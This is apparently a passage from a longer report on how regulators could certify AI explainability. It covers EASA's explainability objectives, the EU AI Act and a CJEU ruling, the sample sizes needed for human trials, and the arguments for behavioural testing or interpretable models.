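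EASA writes that explainability must be "operationalised", or turned into things an assessor can observe, before anyone can measure it. It proposes five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction (how much detail the explanation gives), timeliness and validity. Its explainability objectives are numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19. The first nine serve developers, certifiers and accident investigators, and the rest serve people who work with the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

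How much explanation those people need depends on what the system does. A better display of nearby traffic needs nothing beyond the existing rules for cockpit design, but an assistant that recommends where to divert a flight needs to explain its advice because the pilot has to judge it.

None of the 19 objectives sets a numerical threshold that an explanation must reach. The last column of the table below gives the sort of evidence that could show a failure. This column is an interpretation, since EASA seldom names a test.

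| Objectives | What the company should do | What could show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 to 03 | List who besides the end users needs explanations, what for, and which methods will provide them | A missing or unconvincing document |
| EXP-04 | Have the system indicate its confidence in its output | Confidence that doesn't match how often the output is right |
| EXP-05 to 08 | Have the system detect and record inputs, outputs and confidence outside the specified limits | A case outside the limits that the system missed |
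| EXP-09 | Record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | An incident that investigators can't reconstruct |
| EXP-10, 13 and 15 | Decide which outputs need explaining, in how much detail and when | A missing or unconvincing document |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Users who misread them |
| EXP-12 | Make explanations useful for judging whether a decision is appropriate | Users who judge no better with them |
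| EXP-14 and 16 | Let users adjust the detail, where the system allows it, and ask for more | A missing function |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | An explanation that is false of the system |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Train users to handle warnings, and tell them about unsafe conditions in time | A missing procedure or a late warning |

The most concrete means of compliance are for data recording. The recorder should start no later than the system does. If the system is on board an aircraft, the memory should survive a crash and keep its contents for long periods without power. An engineer can test all of these requirements. But a log contains the system's inputs and outputs, and investigators would still have to work out why the system produced those outputs.

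EXP-03 is much looser. EASA asks the company to identify and document its explanation methods, and gives saliency maps and local approximations (such as LIME) as examples for image systems. A company could meet the objective as written by documenting a method that fails the randomisation checks. EASA does expect explanations to help developers find leftover bias and rule out unintended behaviour, and a known-answer test with a planted shortcut could show whether they do.

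EXP-04 is the easiest objective to quantify. If the diversion assistant reports 90% confidence in each of 200 recommendations and only 150 are right, it is overconfident by 15 points. The objective doesn't limit this gap, but a certifier easily could. Such a limit may also help users more than a limit on the explanations would. When Bansal and colleagues showed people an AI's recommendation and its confidence, also highlighting the important words did not clearly improve those people's decisions.

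### Objectives that need tests with people

EXP-12 comes close to requiring appropriate reliance. EASA counts an explanation as relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. A certifier could test this in a flight simulator by making some of the assistant's recommendations wrong, for example by feeding it an old weather report. Pilots with explanations should then reject more of the wrong recommendations than pilots without them, without rejecting more of the right ones.

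The anticipated means of compliance doesn't include such a test. It lists things an explanation might contain, such as the goal of the action, the weight given to each factor, the trade-offs between cost and risk, and the sources of the data. A certifier could tick off every item without learning whether the explanation helps pilots catch more mistakes. The weights are especially doubtful because, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, they may not show what a small change in a factor would do to the output.

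EXP-13 asks the company to choose the amount of detail partly by how much users trust the system, and EASA suggests that users who trust it might accept less. But a pilot who trusts the assistant too much is also most likely to miss its mistakes, and a less detailed explanation makes them harder to notice. *Adjust for Trust* makes a similar suggestion about explanations that argue in the system's favour. Withholding those could help a trusting user, which isn't true of information such as the source of the weather data.

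Developers often treat trust as the aim. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes a support tool with an added layer of explanations, and presents explainability largely as a way to build trust. EASA's paper gives the counterexample of an explanation that warns of a malfunction, which will not and should not increase trust in the system. If certification rewarded higher trust ratings, it would penalise that explanation.

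### How a certifier could test validity

In EXP-17, EASA asks the company to ensure that the explanation is valid for every output that matters to the task. This objective comes closest to requiring faithfulness. Validity is also the only one of the five attributes for which EASA offers no anticipated means of compliance.

A perturbation test could check explanations, at least those that make a definite claim. Suppose the assistant recommends diverting to Lyon instead of Geneva and gives fog at Geneva as the reason. The company would first have to write down what such a reason means. If it means that the assistant would have chosen Geneva in clear weather, a tester can clear the fog in the simulator and run the assistant again. If it still recommends Lyon, the explanation fails. It might fail because a second reason, such as a closed runway, would have ruled out Geneva on its own. The explanation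 should then have mentioned both reasons, because a pilot who hears that the fog has lifted might otherwise turn back towards Geneva.

Aviation has an advantage over most other fields, where testers have no agreed way to choose realistic changes. EASA already asks companies to define the conditions in which a system will operate, including the range and distribution of its inputs. A tester could choose realistic changes within those conditions, so the company could not pick only those that suit its method.

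The test would also take little effort. If the true share of invalid explanations is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ randomly chosen cases is $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.01$, this falls below 5% at $n = 299$, so 299 cases without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of explanations are invalid. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are invalid would take 2,995 cases, which a simulator could probably run in days.

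Engineers often replace a slow physics simulation with a fast machine learning model that imitates it. For the fast model's results to count as evidence, EASA already asks that its accuracy be comparable to the simulation's credibility, or that the company compensate for the shortfall. LIME also fits a simple model to imitate a complicated one, but EASA's explanation objectives contain no equivalent requirement.

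The figures are missing for understandable reasons. Best practice for explanations was still being researched in 2024, and EASA warned that current technology might not be able to meet some of its objectives. Regulators also have a tradition of certifying cockpit designs without figures. Manufacturers must design cockpits that make errors less likely and easier to correct, but the accompanying guidance treats the probability of a crew error as impossible to predict.

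EASA expected to use industry standards and a research project called MLEAP to complete its means of compliance. According to a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, MLEAP dealt with how well models generalise, whether their data are complete and representative, and how robust the models are. The paper does not list explanations among the project's topics. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the main industry standard, ED-324, as still in development, with a target date of December 2026.

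### The 2025 proposal and its follow-up

EASA began to turn this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The consultation was open for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

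The largest change is therefore in legal status. A company could treat the Concept Paper as a forecast of what EASA would want, whereas specifications can become the basis for an approval. The general framework must first be linked to existing aviation rules. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that a second proposal would do this (*Navigating the Runway*).

Other features of the proposal would make explanations easier to test. According to Halldale, EASA would not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. Companies would have to introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes, define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations. Explainability is one element of the framework, alongside robustness and human oversight. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show EASA moving some of the material on how people interact with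 AI from its ethics objectives to its explainability objectives.

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules or stored knowledge). It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent during the operation.

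In the conference paper, EASA summarises what it wants from explanations by saying that their level should be "fit for the safety and operational context". This tells a company what to consider when it designs an explanation, but doesn't help an assessor decide whether the result is good enough. The paper also suggests questions that authorities could put to companies, such as what evidence validates the system and whether it covers abnormal and extreme conditions. The only question about explanations is how the company has addressed them.

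### The AI Act and the European Court

The AI Act covers far more than aviation. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Checking whether people can pay back a loan is a high-risk use, so the article would apply to the bank's model. A test could measure whether the model is transparent enough for that purpose by checking whether the loan officers interpret its recommendations correctly and follow the right ones, but the Act doesn't set a minimum. The instructions supplied with a high-risk system must state its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but they need only describe, where applicable, what the system can provide to explain its output.

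Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Part of what the organisation must explain is its own procedure. If a loan officer refused an applicant after reading a model's recommendation, the bank would have to explain how the recommendation affected the refusal, which no feature attribution can show.

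An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) notes that both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the British version already give people a right to an explanation of automated or partly automated decisions that significantly affect them. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on what such an explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-checking company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check rated their credit as too weak.

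The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Handing over the algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

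In effect, the judgment calls for an explanation that is both faithful and understandable. Its suggestion about changed data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, one of the few kinds of explanation described in law that a simple test could prove wrong. American rules also require accurate reasons when credit is refused, but lenders need not describe what would have changed the decision.

A true counterfactual can still be a poor choice of explanation. The bank could truthfully tell the refused applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, without mentioning that correcting one wrongly recorded payment would also have been enough. This answer would pass a test of validity. To catch the omission, an authority would have to ask whether the bank had told the applicant about the changes she could most easily make or check.

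### What the standards add

Laws often leave figures to technical standards. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one the European Commission has officially cited for the purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Such a standard would work much like a means of compliance in aviation. The European standards bodies have drafted a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers transparency, record-keeping and human oversight.

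ISO/IEC published the technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* in September 2025. According to the scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body, it describes methods for reaching explainability objectives and gives guidance on which method suits which objective. A summary of the document lists ways of evaluating explanations among its contents. The specification should help a bank that doesn't know where to start, but under that scope the bank still sets its own objectives, so it can set modest ones and meet them with a modest explanation.

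IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for autonomous systems, rates transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers such as lawyers. For users, a system reaches level 3 if they can ask for a brief and immediate explanation of what it has just done, and level 4 if they can ask what it would do in a given situation. The levels rank the functions a system offers. They don't measure how often its answers are right or whether anyone benefits from them, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain in transparency. An assessor can test a level 4 system's answers by asking what it would do in a situation, putting it in that situation and comparing what it does with what it said.

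A document from Danish Standards goes further, with an approach that can be used to assess whether transparency is "at an adequate level". It defines transparency as an explanation of how a system arrived at a conclusion, which a reviewer can obtain from the system's inference trace and the origin of its data. This definition would have suited MYCIN's hand-written rules, but a neural network's trace is a very long list of multiplications and additions, from which a reviewer would learn very little.

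### How many people it takes to certify a gain

Suppose a regulator decided to certify the transparency gain directly. The bank claims that auditors predict 60% of its model's decisions correctly without explanations and 70% with them. The certifier assigns people at random to two groups, shows explanations to one of them, and asks each person for one prediction. The number of people needed in each group is about

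$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. For a rise from 60% to 70%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.21)}{0.01} \approx 353$$

or 706 people altogether. A rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 per group, because halving the gain roughly quadruples the number. The two-point rise that Hong and Roth measured with GPT-4's explanations would take about 9,200 per group. Most of the experiments described above had far fewer participants, which is one reason why so many of their results are compatible with no effect.

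Asking each person for several predictions helps, but less than it might seem, because one person's answers resemble each other. If $m$ is the number of predictions per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the total number of predictions has to grow by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each person makes 20 predictions and the correlation is 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 690 predictions, or 35 people. With a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 85 people. A large bank could find that many auditors, but a certifier would have a harder time finding 85 pilots per group who are qualified on one type of aircraft and can spend a day in a simulator. The certifier could have each pilot work both with and without explanations, on different cases, so that differences in skill largely cancel out. However, what pilots learn from the explanations may help them in the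 cases without explanations, which would make the gain look smaller.

### What else a certificate would need

Showing that a gain exists is easier than showing that it is large enough. Suppose the regulator requires a gain of at least 10 percentage points, with the whole 95% confidence interval above that. A product that raises accuracy from 60% to exactly 70% would pass only about one time in 40, however many people took part. A product that raises it to 75% would need about 1,340 people per group, with one prediction each, for an 80% chance of passing. The regulator could instead accept any measured gain of 10 points or more, but then a product with a true gain of exactly 10 points would pass about half the time.

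Nobody has established that 10 is the right number either. It would have to depend on how harmful a mistake would be, and one threshold would not be enough for systems that advise people. The loan officers in the earlier example made as many correct decisions with explanations as without, but caught fewer of the model's mistakes. A certificate for such a system should therefore also require that people reject wrong recommendations with explanations at least as often as without them.

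The certificate also has to state the type of user and the task. EASA recognises that novices and experts need different amounts of detail, and a gain measured with experienced controllers may not hold for trainees. If the bank certifies an explanation by testing it on its own auditors, the certificate is no evidence that the explanation works for applicants.

Measurement is also difficult because models change. A bank that updates its model every month and repeats the 706-person test each time would need 8,472 participants a year. EASA's position on updates helps, since a system that cannot learn in operation changes only when somebody deliberately changes it. Issue 2 lists the objectives a company has to revisit when it reuses an approved model. For a new application, the company has to revisit all of EXP-01 to EXP-09, but for new computing hardware it does not have to revisit the choice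 of explanation methods. The list does not include EXP-17, though a change to the model could make a previously valid explanation false.

It would take less work to run a validity test after every update and repeat the experiment with people only when the explanations have changed substantially. This would work only if the validity test predicted the gain measured in the experiment, which is the kind of link that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) wanted researchers to establish.

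Finally, companies will prepare for any test they have to pass. A useless explanation has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, but a vendor that runs 20 separate trials and submits the best has a chance of

$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%$$

Registering every trial in advance would prevent this. Other tricks depend on the design of the test. A vendor could withhold the refusal rate from the group that gets no explanations, or pick cases for which its explanations happen to work. If a language model does the predicting, the explanation can score well by revealing what the class labels mean, as Poché and colleagues showed. The certifier should therefore choose the cases, after the vendor has fixed the model and the explanation method. It should also check the system in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the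 test and reduced emissions only while it was running.

### Certifying behaviour instead

A regulator might prefer to test what a system does rather than require explanations. The philosopher Alex John London defended a version of this approach for medicine in a 2019 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, because trials showed they were effective. London argued that diagnostic systems should likewise have to be shown to be accurate and reliable, and that requiring explanations could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate system.

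*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It cites Carvell and colleagues, who tested AI agents with an assessment framework based on the simulator course for trainee controllers. Trainees qualify by handling traffic safely in front of an examiner, who does not inspect how their brains work.

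EASA's framework already relies heavily on evidence of how a system behaves. Its concept of learning assurance covers the evidence that a model performs as required and works on new data, and EASA regards explanations as impractical without that evidence. A system that often gives wrong advice should fail certification however well it explains itself.

The strongest reply is that testing alone is an impractical way to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Aviation rules generally expect such failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic as for the 299 cases above, showing this would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Engineers avoid this problem with conventional software by tracing each part of the code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* points out that they can't do this with the weights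 of a trained network. *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that certifiers should move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", with explanations as a second source of evidence about why a model may fail.

The argument shows why understanding would be valuable, but not that present methods provide it. No explanation method has a record that would justify relying on it for a failure rate of one in a billion. EASA's current approach is more cautious. According to Halldale, it would at first limit how critical an AI-dependent function may be. That seems sensible, because limiting the possible harm doesn't depend on anyone's ability to interpret the model.

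Behavioural tests also don't help the refused applicant. Even if they show that the bank's model is right about 95% of borrowers, she still doesn't know whether she is among the other 5%, or what she could do about it.

### Using models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, suggested that for some high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. She argued that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it agreed with the model completely, it would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches 90% of a model's outputs gets the other 10% wrong.

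Rudin argued that such a model often exists when the data consist of meaningful measurements, as in credit or criminal justice. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A few rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences, short enough to fit on an index card, predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Pilots' representatives in the European Cockpit Association take a similar position on aircraft, and told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can follow their inputs, processing and decisions.

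One weakness in Rudin's argument is that an explanation need not describe the whole model. "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" can be true of a black box, because it is a single claim about one applicant. Her objection applies more to simple models offered as general stand-ins for complicated ones.

A readable model may also make nothing transparent to its users, as happened with the eight-feature apartment formula. A certifier could skip the faithfulness test for such a model, because the formula is the model itself, but would still need to find out whether anyone can use it.

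The approach is also hard to apply to photographs and language, where the inputs are pixels or words and the successful models are very large. Rudin acknowledged that interpretable models can take more skill and effort to build, and she worked on image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Strict certification may encourage that effort. In 2024, EASA noticed that some companies were returning to systems built on explicit knowledge because of its safety standards.
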